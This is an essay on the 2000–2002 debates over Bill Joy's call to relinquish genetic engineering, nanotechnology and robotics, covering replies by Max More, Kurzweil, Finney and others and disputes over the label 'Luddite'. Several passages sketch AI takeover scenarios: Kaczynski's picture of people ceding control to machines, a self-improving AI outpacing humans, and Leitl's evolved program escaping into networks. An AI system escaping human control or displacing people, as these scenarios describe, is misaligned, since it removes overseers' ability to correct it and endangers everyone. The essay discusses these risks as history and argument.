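Yudkowsky recommended "selective support", which meant picking a technology you like and trying to accelerate it. He had made a similar proposal on 29 August 1999, to "steer towards AI" and leave nanotechnology alone. He argued in the book that regulation and relinquishment achieve nothing until their supporters win enough political power, whereas every extra supporter of a Friendly AI project does some good at once. The Singularity Institute was his own attempt at selective support. The strategy suits someone who thinks that one of the dangerous technologies will protect humanity from the others. Den Otter, who did not think so, had considered the strategy in September 1999. He wrote that he would have liked just to stimulate the good technologies, but that this "may simply not be good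 enough".

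## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies, and the replies

Den Otter had urged one mailing list to hold dangerous technologies back for as long as possible. In March 2000 Bill Joy, who was far better known, made a similar case in *Wired*. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. At Berkeley he had written the text editor vi and much of the university's version of the Unix operating system, and he had since worked on microprocessors and Java. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that three promising technologies could wipe out humanity, and that people should stop pursuing the most dangerous knowledge behind them.

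### Joy's argument

The three technologies were genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent machines. Joy thought they differed from earlier dangers, such as bombs, because their products could copy themselves. (If the number of robots doubled every hour, for example, one robot would become about 17 million in a day.) Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying is a familiar nuisance that can at worst bring down the network, whereas an engineered plague would harm people.

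He also thought knowledge alone would be enough to use these technologies. Like Bradbury on the Extropians list, he contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and closely guarded information. Biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, and wrote of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He explained to Casey Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), that as genetics and nanotechnology became computational sciences, more of the work would move from the laboratory to the computer, and the barrier to entry would fall until it disappeared.

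Small groups or individuals could then do what only governments could do before. But Joy told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond megalomaniac than about "some sort of normal business venture" with a disastrous result that nobody had foreseen, because the police can do little about such a venture. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but competing companies were developing the new technologies for a great deal of money.

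Joy considered two other ways to avoid the dangers and rejected both. One was Drexler's proposal for active shields, the defensive nanomachines that Evans distrusted. Joy objected that nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the living world, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He told Walker that attackers have the advantage because "defense has to be perfect", since defenders must stop every virus, including ones that nobody has seen before. The other was emigrating into space, which he rejected because it would leave most people behind and the dangers might follow the emigrants. He instead called for relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

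The premises fit engineered disease best, since viruses already copy themselves and kill people. They fit nanotechnology less well. Joy admitted that physicists had once convinced him it might never work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. But a molecular circuit is much simpler than a machine that builds copies of itself. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, an almost line-by-line reply to the essay, the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel (2000) pointed out that nobody had built a self-copying machine in the half century since John von Neumann described one.

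Joy took his main fear about robots from Moravec, who expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until human beings could not afford to live. This danger had little to do with small groups. Finney (2000), in *Re: Responses to Joy in Wired*, thought it unfortunate that Joy had lumped together three technologies with such different dangers. The complaint is fair, and it affects the choice of remedy, because keeping a recipe secret might stop a plague but would do nothing about an economy that can run without people.

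Joy cited two estimates of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy did not mention that Leslie's figure covered the next five centuries. Both figures were guesses, but a risk a tenth as large would still be enormous.

### How Joy came to quote Kaczynski

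Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether robots could be conscious, and he gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. A long quotation under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" troubled Joy most. He discovered that Kaczynski had written it only when he turned the page.

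In the passage, Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people can, and he describes two possible outcomes. People may hand over more and more decisions, because the machines make better ones, until society is too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Or a small elite may keep control of the machines and no longer need everyone else. The elite might exterminate the rest of the population if it were ruthless, or, if it were kind, keep them fed, busy and psychologically adjusted, with the status of domestic animals.

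Joy "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" by Kaczynski, which he read as a warning about unintended consequences, like the resistant bacteria that people had bred by overusing antibiotics. He accepted nothing else from Kaczynski, and called the bombings murderous and "criminally insane". One of them had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski a Luddite, but thought the label did not refute the argument. Joy denied being a Luddite himself, but Burch classed him with them. Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial society, whereas Joy believed that the Industrial Revolution had "immeasurably improved everyone's life".

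The quotation still did Joy harm. Toth-Fejel took Kaczynski's premise to be that people are worth only the work they do, and it frightened him that Joy accepted it. This seems unfair to Joy, since one can fear an elite that values people in that way without sharing its values. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, found the general shock curious. He asked whether people would also be shocked if Kaczynski had written that the sun will rise tomorrow, and why someone who does evil things must be wrong about everything. Another list member replied on 7 April that Joy had agreed with something central to Kaczynski's outlook, which is different from sharing his taste in art. That is true, but it doesn't affect whether the forecast is right.

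### What he proposed in practice

Joy cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He said the reasoning was that creating these weapons for the first time would take an enormous effort, but rogue states or terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer if nobody created them. Den Otter had given the same reason for acting before a technology exists. Joy could also point to a government that had acted on it, and to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed in 1972 and 1993.

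The example supports Joy's proposal less than he wanted. The United States gave up biological weapons, but its laboratories went on studying dangerous germs and developing vaccines. Joy was asking for limits on knowledge itself, in fields where he admitted that commercial and military uses "do not divide clearly". The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly went on making them.

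To check compliance, Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", covering companies and computer networks as well as physical sites. He noted that inspection gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work. Firms would have to reveal trade secrets, so he suggested new protection for intellectual property in exchange. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action. The inspections he took as his model barely existed, since the 1972 biological weapons treaty had no system for them and talks on adding one collapsed in 2001.

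Scientists and engineers would also adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, under which they would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction and would report such work even at great personal sacrifice. The code could help where inspections fail, because colleagues usually know what a laboratory is really doing. It would do little to stop terrorists, who would not take it seriously, but it might well prevent the careless business venture that Joy told Walker he feared more.

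Finney complained on 14 March that Joy had ignored the dangers of universal monitoring and the deaths among the world's poor if economic growth stopped. In a second message that day he wrote that Joy wanted a surveillance state "that would dwarf anything in history". Finney was right about the poor, and largely right about monitoring, because Joy had mentioned the loss of privacy only as an obstacle to his plan. Joy, who was very rich, had also written that people must look beyond "the culture of perpetual economic growth". Finney suggested that he first give away his wealth and try a few years of subsistence farming in Zaire.

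The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to forgo. In the excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he points out that even with hindsight people cannot settle whether cars have been good or bad for society. That is a good objection to having a committee weigh every harm and benefit of an invention, but a weaker objection to a rule against things that might kill everybody, because nobody has to work out whether an engineered plague would be good on balance.

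### More's reply: relinquishment cannot work

Max More replied to Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published on the Extropy Institute's website on 7 May 2000. He began by criticizing Joy for not having done the reading, but made several errors himself. He wrote that Joy had overheard Kurzweil talking with Moravec, but Kurzweil was talking with Searle. He also complained that Joy never discusses Kurzweil's forecast that people will gradually merge with their machines. Joy does discuss it, and rejects it because he doubts that someone downloaded into a machine would still be human.

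More's first objection was that the policy was unworkable. Joy had written of what might happen "if we could agree, as a species". More replied that six billion people do not agree and never will, because the technologies offer them huge benefits as well as weapons. He argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so they could hardly stop every company and hidden group from working on something easier to hide. Only the responsible would hold back, he wrote, leaving "powerful abilities in the hands of those full of hatred". He equated unilateral relinquishment with unilateral disarmament, and hoped that Joy would not become the Neville Chamberlain of 21st-century technology. He wanted open societies to speed up their research so that they would have the best defences.

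The first step doesn't prove enough, because a ban needs only enough governments willing and able to stop everyone else, not the consent of six billion people. More answered that enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia", but that is an objection to a ban's consequences, not its feasibility. He left the argument about authoritarian control for another essay. His nuclear example is also disputable. He was thinking of the countries that had acquired the bomb, while den Otter, who considered non-proliferation a great success, was thinking of those that had not.

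More's case is much stronger when it rests on Joy's own premises. If the new technologies need no rare materials or large facilities, they will be harder to police than uranium. The same facts that make them frightening therefore make a ban less likely to work. Joy saw this difficulty and called it "not an unsolvable one", but did not show how to solve it.

The argument about disarmament depends on whether having a technology protects a country from others who have it. Good vaccines make a country safer from somebody else's plague, but its own stock of plague does not. In response, More could fairly say that vaccine research requires much of the same biology, so a ban broad enough to prevent the weapon might also prevent the vaccine. But his plan to accelerate would also spread the knowledge faster, which would help attackers more than defenders if Joy was right that attackers have the advantage.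 More did not address this point.

He was least convincing about AI. He considered genetic engineering "an insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. He wrote that transhumanists had already addressed "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI" and granted that they must continue to. He listed some specific safeguards for nanotechnology, but for AI he asked only for "more thought" about how to limit a runaway superintelligence. Because he believed no one could prevent machine intelligence, he advised people to absorb it into their bodies and organisations as fast as possible, so that humans and machines would not be in contest. This advice assumes that machines will improve slowly enough for people to keep up. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to finish improving itself before anyone had time to panic, in which case brain implants would come much too late. The admission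 that AI could run away also weakens the argument about disarmament, because a government cannot use an AI as a weapon if it cannot control it.

### Pascal's Wager and mere survival

More's second objection was that relinquishment is unethical. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the 17th-century argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might win eternity in heaven, whereas disbelief gains little and risks eternity in hell. On this reading, Joy treats relinquishment as a small sacrifice that avoids an immense loss. More agreed that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it drastically cut the risk and required little sacrifice. But he thought that Joy, like Pascal, had skewed the comparison. More believed that a global ban had practically no chance of succeeding and that a partial ban would increase the danger. He also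 argued that relinquishment would do huge harm by prolonging illness and hunger that the technologies could have relieved, and by letting deaths from ageing continue.

The comparison is not quite fair. Pascal's argument is notorious because an infinite prize justifies the bet at any probability, however small. Joy was talking about a finite loss and odds near one in three, and people buy insurance against much smaller risks. More himself acknowledged that extinction is not as bad as eternity in hell. Finney came closer to the real weakness, which is that Joy had done little to defend his odds. Finney recalled a slogan from the panic over the millennium computer bug, "It's not the odds, it's the stakes", and admitted that he had been fooled too. He had learned from it that the odds also matter.

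More's claim that a partial ban increases the danger is a better objection, and it does not rely on Pascal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 30 per cent if nobody attempts a ban, and that an attempt has one chance in ten of succeeding and cutting the risk to 5 per cent. If failure leaves the risk at 30 per cent, the overall risk is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 30, or 27.5 per cent, and the attempt is worth making unless its drawbacks are too great. If failure raises the risk to 35 per cent, because the work has passed to worse people, the overall risk is 32 per cent and the attempt does harm. The break-even point is a rise of just under three percentage points. If the chance of success is one in a hundred, which is nearer to More's opinion, the break-even point falls to about a quarter of a point. Neither man had evidence precise enough to settle such a question.

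More also argued that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it did improve humanity's chances of survival, because he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". He valued the free search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits. Joy had quoted Nietzsche on the danger of seeking truth at any price, and More accused him of misusing Nietzsche, who had relished that danger. More seems to have read Nietzsche correctly, but that doesn't show that Nietzsche's view was sound.

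Extinction would end the search for knowledge along with everything else, so even someone who shares More's values has a strong reason to avoid it. More's best reply would be that a permanent ban could end the search too, though Joy had proposed to stop only some of it. Many people would agree that some things are worth risking one's life for, but everyone would bear the risk of extinction. More appealed to the six billion people who would never agree to give up these technologies, but he did not ask whether they would agree to a serious chance of dying for humanity's self-transcendence.

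### Fine-grained relinquishment

*Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), the press release for More's essay, listed Kurzweil among those "rebutting" Joy, but Kurzweil was closer to Joy than that suggests. In *Promise and Peril*, published that October, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies Joy warned about were impossible. They disagreed about how much to give up. Kurzweil took Joy to want an end to whole fields such as nanotechnology, and argued that this could not work because nanotechnology resulted from a drive throughout industry to make things smaller, not from a single project that anyone could cancel. Like Yudkowsky, he expected a ban to drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists.

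Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, giving up particular dangerous designs or uses while keeping the rest of the field. His main example was a Foresight Institute guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. He also suggested a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. Under the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would instead have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so an escaped machine could not keep copying itself. Max More also cited Merkle's design, along with Drexler's recommendation to build machines that quickly stop working unless someone supplies an essential ingredient that is rare in nature.

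Merkle had already defended his broadcast architecture against Joy on 1 April 2000, at a Stanford symposium that Douglas Hofstadter organised on whether robots would replace humanity by 2100. Mike Linksvayer (2000) reported on it to the Extropians in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*. He thought that Joy was wrong and annoying, and that Merkle was right but "extremely annoying", because Merkle made wisecracks about the architecture and did not try to answer Joy's points. Linksvayer had never heard of the architecture and, going only on intuition, was not convinced by it. He thought that storing instructions inside a tiny machine should take very few resources, so leaving them out would save little. He thought it would be simpler and safer to build machines that did one task a set number of times and then stopped working. He also pointed out that machines controlled by broadcast would have security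 bugs, so somebody could send them bad instructions. This worry is serious, because whoever captured the server might control every machine that received its broadcasts.

Kurzweil conceded that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, because living things carry their own DNA. He hoped nanotechnology would eventually replace the DNA. Until then, the safeguard was unavailable for biotechnology, which he expected to become dangerous first.

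All these designs protect against accidents among people who choose to use them, but a terrorist would leave them out. More admitted that less cautious developers would refuse even fine-grained relinquishment, and Toth-Fejel that malicious self-copying machines are "difficult to defend against". Kurzweil therefore also wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance, which brought him fairly close to the monitoring that Finney had attacked in Joy's plan. In a letter to *Wired*, which a list member copied into *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), Kurzweil wrote that fine-grained relinquishment would not solve the problem by itself but would give people more time to develop defences. Vinge, in the same batch of letters, liked granularity but warned against any relinquishment that needs "nonrelinquished enforcement", where the police can catch users of a forbidden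 technology only by using it themselves.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, because they copy themselves and people had still learned to live with them. He estimated that they did less than a tenth of 1 per cent as much damage as computers and networks did good, and he expected a far more intense effort against anything lethal. But antivirus makers often learn about a new virus from the first machines it infects. In a lethal plague, the first infected would be people, and a fast plague could spread widely before anyone had a remedy.

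Kurzweil repeated the trick that had caught Joy. He quoted "one observer" as saying that we can't keep the good parts of technology without the bad, then revealed that the observer was Kaczynski and agreed with him about how deeply the benefits and dangers are entangled. This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's proposal to remove only the bad parts, unless the knowledge is entangled but its products are not. The same microbiology leads to both vaccines and weapons, for example, but a country can still decline to make the weapons. The treaty on biological weapons, Joy's favourite precedent, works on that principle, so it supports Kurzweil's position better than Joy's.

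The two may not have been far apart. Joy wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies, thought that rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing, and told Walker that people might extend their lives substantially in their present bodies. He never said where he would draw the line, and according to Linksvayer, he gave hardly any details at Stanford of what relinquishment would involve.

### What the critics conceded

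Most of the critics who knew the subject accepted that Joy was describing real dangers. Linksvayer considered many of Joy's concerns valid, though he suspected him of courting fame. He did not get the impression that the other speakers at Stanford ruled out human extinction. In *Re: Bill Joy again*, Yudkowsky (2001) defended Joy's most alarming sentence, about "the further perfection of extreme evil", against a list member who thought Joy had lost his mind. Yudkowsky wrote that Joy was "perfectly right", that the threats were "more or less real", and that only the remedies were unworkable.

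Some list members welcomed the publicity. Ken Clements (2000) told the list that the essay would be a watershed because it told the public that "This Stuff is Real". The public was more sympathetic to Joy than the Extropians had expected. *Wired* printed responses from 85 readers, and the list member who summarised them was disappointed that most were generally favourable.

People agreed less about what they should try to save. On 13 March a list member explained in *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that Extropians would not support a world of grey goo, or one in which a biotechnology mistake had killed everybody. But they accepted that humanity might change greatly, and even become wholly non-biological, which many other people would regard as no better than extinction. Hanson thought this intuition lay behind Joy's essay. He compared Joy to a grumpy grandfather who disinherits his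 grandson for being too different, and forgets how little his own distant ancestors would have approved of him. The comparison works for descendants who change gradually and by choice, but it doesn't cover Joy's other fear, that a plague or a machine would kill people who had made no such choice.

Joy and Kurzweil came to agree about engineered disease. In 2005 the American government published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) protested in *The New York Times*, in *A recipe for destruction*. In the passage that Boing Boing (2005) reprinted, they called the decision "extremely foolish" and argued that making the virus from its published sequence would be easier than building an atomic bomb from a published design, since it takes no plutonium or enriched uranium. They asked for international agreements among scientific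 organisations to limit such publications and, in lines that the Foresight Institute quoted, for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses. Like Joy in 2000, they wanted to limit knowledge, but this limit was narrow enough for Kurzweil to support. The danger came from the field that More had dismissed as insignificant.

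## Whether opponents of technology were rightly called Luddites

Joy said he was not a Luddite, but Greg Burch thought the word had to be broad enough to include people like Joy. In January 2000, *Re: SOC: Opposition to Transhumanism* (Burch, 2000) described his personal project to collect links to groups with at least one "anti-progress" idea or value. He insisted that it was not really an enemies list. It covered environmentalists, followers of Jeremy Rifkin and the religious right, and he considered religious fundamentalism the greatest threat to the goal of transcending the human animal. It pained him to list the greens, because he was a wilderness guide who felt more at home outdoors than in any city. He had started calling himself a "conservationist" to distance himself from Greenpeace.

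### Burch's case for the word

That June a friend chided another writer for using the word "fascist" carelessly, and Burch for using "luddite". Burch (2000), in *SOC: "Fascists" and "Luddites"*, agreed about "fascist", because applying it to petty tyrannies dilutes it, but defended "luddite". He argued that the original Luddites lived so long ago that the word had none of the associations the Second World War gave "fascist", so people could recast it for a new conflict. He also thought it fairly described some people, and named Kaczynski, Rifkin and Prince Charles. He said that people needed to use it more broadly because somebody like Joy was now quoting Kaczynski "WITH APPROVAL" in the mass media. He expected a political struggle over technology, and thought strong words could serve "as bright lights, when used judiciously".

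Burch's own list doesn't look very judicious, since it puts a murderer beside a campaigner and a prince. Prince Charles had complained that genetically modifying food takes mankind into realms that belong to "God and God alone", a remark quoted in Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*. If calling a petty tyrant a fascist dilutes "fascist", then calling the prince a Luddite dilutes "Luddite". Burch also lost the advantage of historical distance by putting Kaczynski first, because readers will think of his mail bombs before the knitting frames the Luddites broke. Joy is an even weaker example, because he had approved of only one of Kaczynski's forecasts.

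Burch had a better argument about politics. In early 2001, list member Jeff Davis dismissed the "luddite-lites" as "mere chittering henny-pennies" with fewer people and less money than their opponents, and suspected that the media had exaggerated the threat. Burch (2001) replied in *Re: SOC/BIO/POL: International Forum on Globalization conference* that the luddite-lites got a respectful hearing in the press, attracted significant funding and were already influencing the European Union's policy on human genetic engineering. He expected an anti-scientific "naturism" to replace Marxism as the leading alternative ideology of the new century.

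Burch thought these groups had gained most by adopting the precautionary principle, the rule that plausible threats of harm warrant protective measures before scientists have settled the question. He argued that the principle shifts the burden of proof to innovators, who must prove a negative: that their technology will do no harm. He wrote that any lawyer knows the burden of proof often decides a case, and that making someone prove a negative beyond reasonable doubt amounts to judging the case beforehand. He compared the principle's name, which suggests ordinary caution, to "pro-life", which had put supporters of abortion rights at a disadvantage until they came up with "pro-choice".

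The objection works against strong versions of the principle. Ronald Bailey, a science writer, described one in Reason's *Live from Extro-5*, under which regulators would have to find every new technology "safe" and "socially necessary" before anyone could sell it. But the wording he quoted to the Extropians that summer is milder. It calls for precautions against a threat of harm "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". That rules out doubt as an excuse for inaction but leaves open how much proof of safety is enough. Drug regulators already put the burden of proof on the manufacturer without demanding certainty, and they approve new drugs every year.

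Burch's point about burdens of proof helps Joy as much as it helps his critics. If the opponents of a technology bear the burden, they may have to prove that a machine nobody has built would kill everyone, and conclusive evidence of that would arrive too late to be useful.

### The Iron Triangle and the Progress Action Coalition

The Extropy Institute held its fifth conference, Extro-5, in San Jose from 15 to 17 June 2001, as part of a plan for a "cultural counter-offensive". Burch gave the banquet address, and the programme listed him as "Luddite Tracker" on a panel about resistance from "bioconservatives and technophobes". He argued that progress faced a united front of three groups, which he called the Iron Triangle. Burch (2002), in *RE: BioLuddites publish primer on Enhancement Wars*, later explained his terms. He used "Guardians" mainly for left-liberals, but also for cultural conservatives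 who wanted to restrict individual choice. He used "Romanticists" for the Greens and "Magicalists" for the traditionally religious.

Burch wrote that message because James Hughes, the secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, had just told the list about the Center for Genetics and Society, a new group that opposed human genetic enhancement. Hughes called the group "bioLuddite". Burch saw the triangle "taking shape before our eyes", since the group had left-liberal staff, used Green language and invited religious people to join in. He later said that his model had made a falsifiable prediction, and that events seemed to have verified it.

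One new organisation is a weak test of Burch's prediction, and the alliance was already visible before he made it. Bailey told the same conference that environmentalists and anti-abortion campaigners were together supporting a bill in Congress to ban human cloning. A shared position on cloning is also poor evidence of a shared hostility to progress, because a Green who distrusts biotechnology companies and a Catholic who believes that an embryo is a person can support the same bill and disagree about almost everything else. The triangle also has no obvious place for someone who believes everything the Extropians said about superintelligence and is frightened for that reason.

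The artist Natasha Vita-More launched the Progress Action Coalition (Pro-Act), which she directed, at Extro-5. Angelica (2001) reported in *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* that it hoped to unite groups against a broad range of neo-Luddites, including Joy, Greenpeace, Rifkin's foundation, the Green party and the people then protesting at a biotechnology conference in San Diego. Hardly anyone at Extro-5 had been following these opponents closely. When Bailey asked the 150 or so participants whether they had heard of the precautionary principle, fewer than ten raised their hands.

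Some of them were angry all the same. Robert Bradbury, who had argued in 1999 that nanotechnology would be hard to police, said that "the blood of billions of people" was on the hands of those who opposed the new technologies. He meant that life-saving treatments would come too late. "What if you're wrong?" he asked them, and the audience applauded. A psychiatrist from Alcor, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, advised the opponents to get therapy.

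Bradbury's charge is reasonable against somebody who blocks a cure, but much less so against somebody who wants to withhold the recipe for a plague. Bailey feared a case of the first kind, in which the cloning bill would also stop research on stem cells. Joy may have belonged to both groups, since the Extropy Institute accused him of wanting to stop altering genes even when this might save a child from incurable cancer. This accusation is hard to reconcile with his kind words about rice with added vitamin A. Joy could also have asked Bradbury the same question, because billions of people would die if Bradbury were wrong about the dangers.

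Vita-More was milder, telling Angelica that Pro-Act did not want to "point a harsh finger". She considered several worries "valid to a degree", including corporate power, genetically modified food, toxins in the environment and who would control people's genetic future. But she thought the campaigners relied more on ideology and fear than on knowledge of the technology. She believed both sides wanted to extend and improve life but disagreed about how far to go, by what means and who should decide. This generous view was probably wrong about Leon Kass, whom Burch had singled out for opposing cloning on grounds of moral disgust, and certainly wrong about Kaczynski.

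The fighting talk made several Extropians uncomfortable. A week after the conference, Finney (2001), in *Re: The meaning of philosophy and the lawn chair*, pointed out that Joy had received plenty of attention but no serious support for a ban. He thought the opponents had a nearly impossible job, because they had to "sell death, sell misery", while the Extropians were offering health and long life. He also gave a moral reason to stop talking about opponents as enemies. Extropians knew that technology would eventually change people more than most of them would be comfortable with, and the public did not know it yet. He therefore thought Extropians had a duty to make sure people were fully informed when they chose, and that those who urged caution were responding naturally to a hard situation.

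In a message that Burch quoted in the same thread, the Australian writer Damien Broderick admired Burch's address but found its rhetoric of battle self-defeating. Sandberg reported that transhumanists at another meeting, TransVision 2001, similarly agreed with Burch's basic message but worried that military metaphors would limit their thinking. Sandberg suggested that they hand Rifkin "a wet squid" instead of picking up his gauntlet, and win real victories while he stood there puzzled.

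### Atkins's objection

Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, did not fit Burch's scheme. In November 2001 Hughes posted an essay by the journalist Michael Lind under the heading *Lind echoes Burch's Extro 5 address* (2001). Lind argued that the religious right and the romantic left share a longing for a pre-modern world. Atkins (2001) replied that treating all spirituality as the enemy was a "huge and splintering mistake". She described herself as profoundly spiritual and "utterly dedicated to human progress and transformation".

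When Burch announced in April 2002 that the Iron Triangle was forming, Atkins (2002) asked how he would counter his opponents' arguments once he had finished "labelling and pigeon-holing them". Burch replied that nobody can understand anything as complex as politics without a system of classification, and that his own came from a lifetime of study in the humanities. He said he knew of no more complete response to the arguments than the Extropian principles, but that the issue was "not philosophical argument, but political and cultural action."

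Atkins answered that a lifetime of study should have produced less broad and less inflammatory terms. She thought people easily become frightened when science reaches something they had never considered changeable, and that this does not make them enemies of progress. She considered it dangerous to assume that they are enemies, because anyone who does will hardly try to talk to them. She thought a healthy society needs conservative members, and that holding off from something new and potentially very disruptive is "not altogether a bad safety". She also doubted Burch's belief that the market would get around any ban, because companies often oppose inventions that would make their own products obsolete.

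Burch was right that political campaigners need to classify people. A lobbyist who wants to defeat a cloning bill has to know who will vote for it and why. But the lobbyist can't learn from that classification whether the bill is a good idea, and Atkins had asked about that. She couldn't have found an answer in the Extropian principles either. They explain why somebody might want to live for centuries, for example, but a person who accepts all of them can still ask Joy's question, which was whether an engineered disease would kill everyone first.

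### Three meanings

People used "Luddite" to mean someone who opposes technology in general, someone who breaks machines, or someone who objects to one use of one technology. A person can be any one of these without being the other two. The original Luddites broke machines, but they were skilled users of the older textile technologies (Fortune, 2023).

Few people have defended a general hostility to technology, but the philosopher Dan Lyons did so in *Are Luddites Confused?* (1979). He defined Luddism as a general presumption that technical progress is bad for people, and distinguished it from opposition to particular inventions. He argued that rational people adopt an invention for the effects they foresee, so those effects are probably good, but that the unforeseen effects are, in practice, random changes to human and natural systems. Random changes usually damage an organised system because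 there are many more ways to disorder it than to order it, just as a blind man who pokes a screwdriver into a watch is unlikely to repair it. Lyons thought modern technology was so powerful that its unforeseen effects far outweighed the foreseen ones. People expected cars to give them mobility, for example, but nobody predicted what cars would do to cities, families, the atmosphere and the politics of the Middle East. He concluded that future technology would probably do more harm than good.

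Lyons answered the objection that people are much better off than they were before modern science by saying that the absolute number of people in misery had grown. He did not think a family with four miserable children and eight happy ones was an improvement on a family with two miserable children and one happy one. Many people would disagree, because they would also count the seven extra happy children.

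A second objection is that people notice damage and repair it. Lyons replied that their repairs are often blind too. People brought mongooses to Hawaii to kill rats, but the mongooses fed by day and the rats by night, and the mongooses wiped out several species of bird. This shows that repairs can fail, but many succeed. His argument is most convincing where a mistake would leave nobody to repair it, so it supports opposing a few technologies, such as engineered plagues, better than it supports opposing technology in general.

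Kaczynski opposed technology in general. Joy, who had praised the Industrial Revolution, did not, and den Otter was even further from doing so. In *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity* (1999), den Otter welcomed "*any* kind of technology that can upgrade a human", because he might be able to use it himself. He was fairly relaxed about grey goo because he considered it stupid. He thought people could trick it or avoid it, perhaps by sheltering behind molten rock or intense radiation while they built a spaceship. A hostile superintelligence worried him far more because it would keep inventing new ways through their defences. In the same message he worried that "the Luddites" might discover AI and do serious damage, so he evidently did not consider himself one.

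The chemist Eugene Leitl also feared AI above all. Leitl (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, reasoned that hardware was improving much faster than the software people wrote for it, so more and more computing power was being used badly. He thought somebody might use artificial evolution to breed a program that used this power far better, and then release it into the network, perhaps by accident. People would soon lose control, and might die as a side effect of the new ecology's "metabolism".

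It is odd to call Leitl anti-technology, because his remedy was more technology. He wanted people to upload themselves and improve until nobody could tell them from the AIs. But uploading would probably take longer to develop than AI, because a program that imitates a brain neuron by neuron would run slowly and use a lot of power. He even wondered whether to upload people who refused, and give them a day or two to decide whether to go on existing.

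If a Luddite is someone who breaks machines, the word fits these four men poorly. Kaczynski told revolutionaries to destroy factories, but he meant his own bombs for people, whom the Luddites hardly ever attacked, so calling him a Luddite is, if anything, too kind. Joy wanted international rules, and den Otter mostly proposed talking to researchers. In 2000 the list separately debated whether fears like Leitl's could justify wrecking a laboratory.

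Den Otter and Leitl fit the narrowest sense of "Luddite", because both objected to superintelligent AI arriving before people could upgrade themselves. Joy fits it only loosely, because he wanted to limit research in three fields. If the word meant anyone who objects to some use of some technology, it would apply to almost everyone in the debate, including Kurzweil and even Yudkowsky, who in 1999 wanted no nanotechnology at all.

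Burch could reply that some groups object to one technology after another until they have objected to everything important. This is the best reason for using "Luddite" more widely, and the Turning Point Project, whose advertisements also attacked industrial agriculture and economic globalisation, is a fair example. A simple test, then, is whether a person can name a powerful new technology that they think should arrive sooner. Den Otter and Leitl would both have immediately named uploading, while Kaczynski could not have named anything.

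Other transhumanists looked for a more exact word. In IEET's *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* (2004), Dale Carrico used "bioconservative" for people who are hesitant about technology in general and strongly oppose modifying human beings. The term describes Kass quite well, but it does not fit people who fear AI, several of whom were eager to be modified.

### From the Luddite Award to "doomers"

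The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used to give an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology ideas. According to Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015), the ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". That definition is broad enough to include companies that dislike competition, which Atkins had said might count as Luddites. The main winners for 2014 were American states that stopped Tesla from selling cars without going through dealers. Protecting a trade from a new competitor is fairly close to what the first Luddites wanted, though the states did it by law.

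For 2015, ITIF (2015) nominated ten candidates for having done the most "to smash the engines of innovation". They included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots" and states that limited automatic licence-plate readers. The "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, including the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, won the public vote with 27 per cent.

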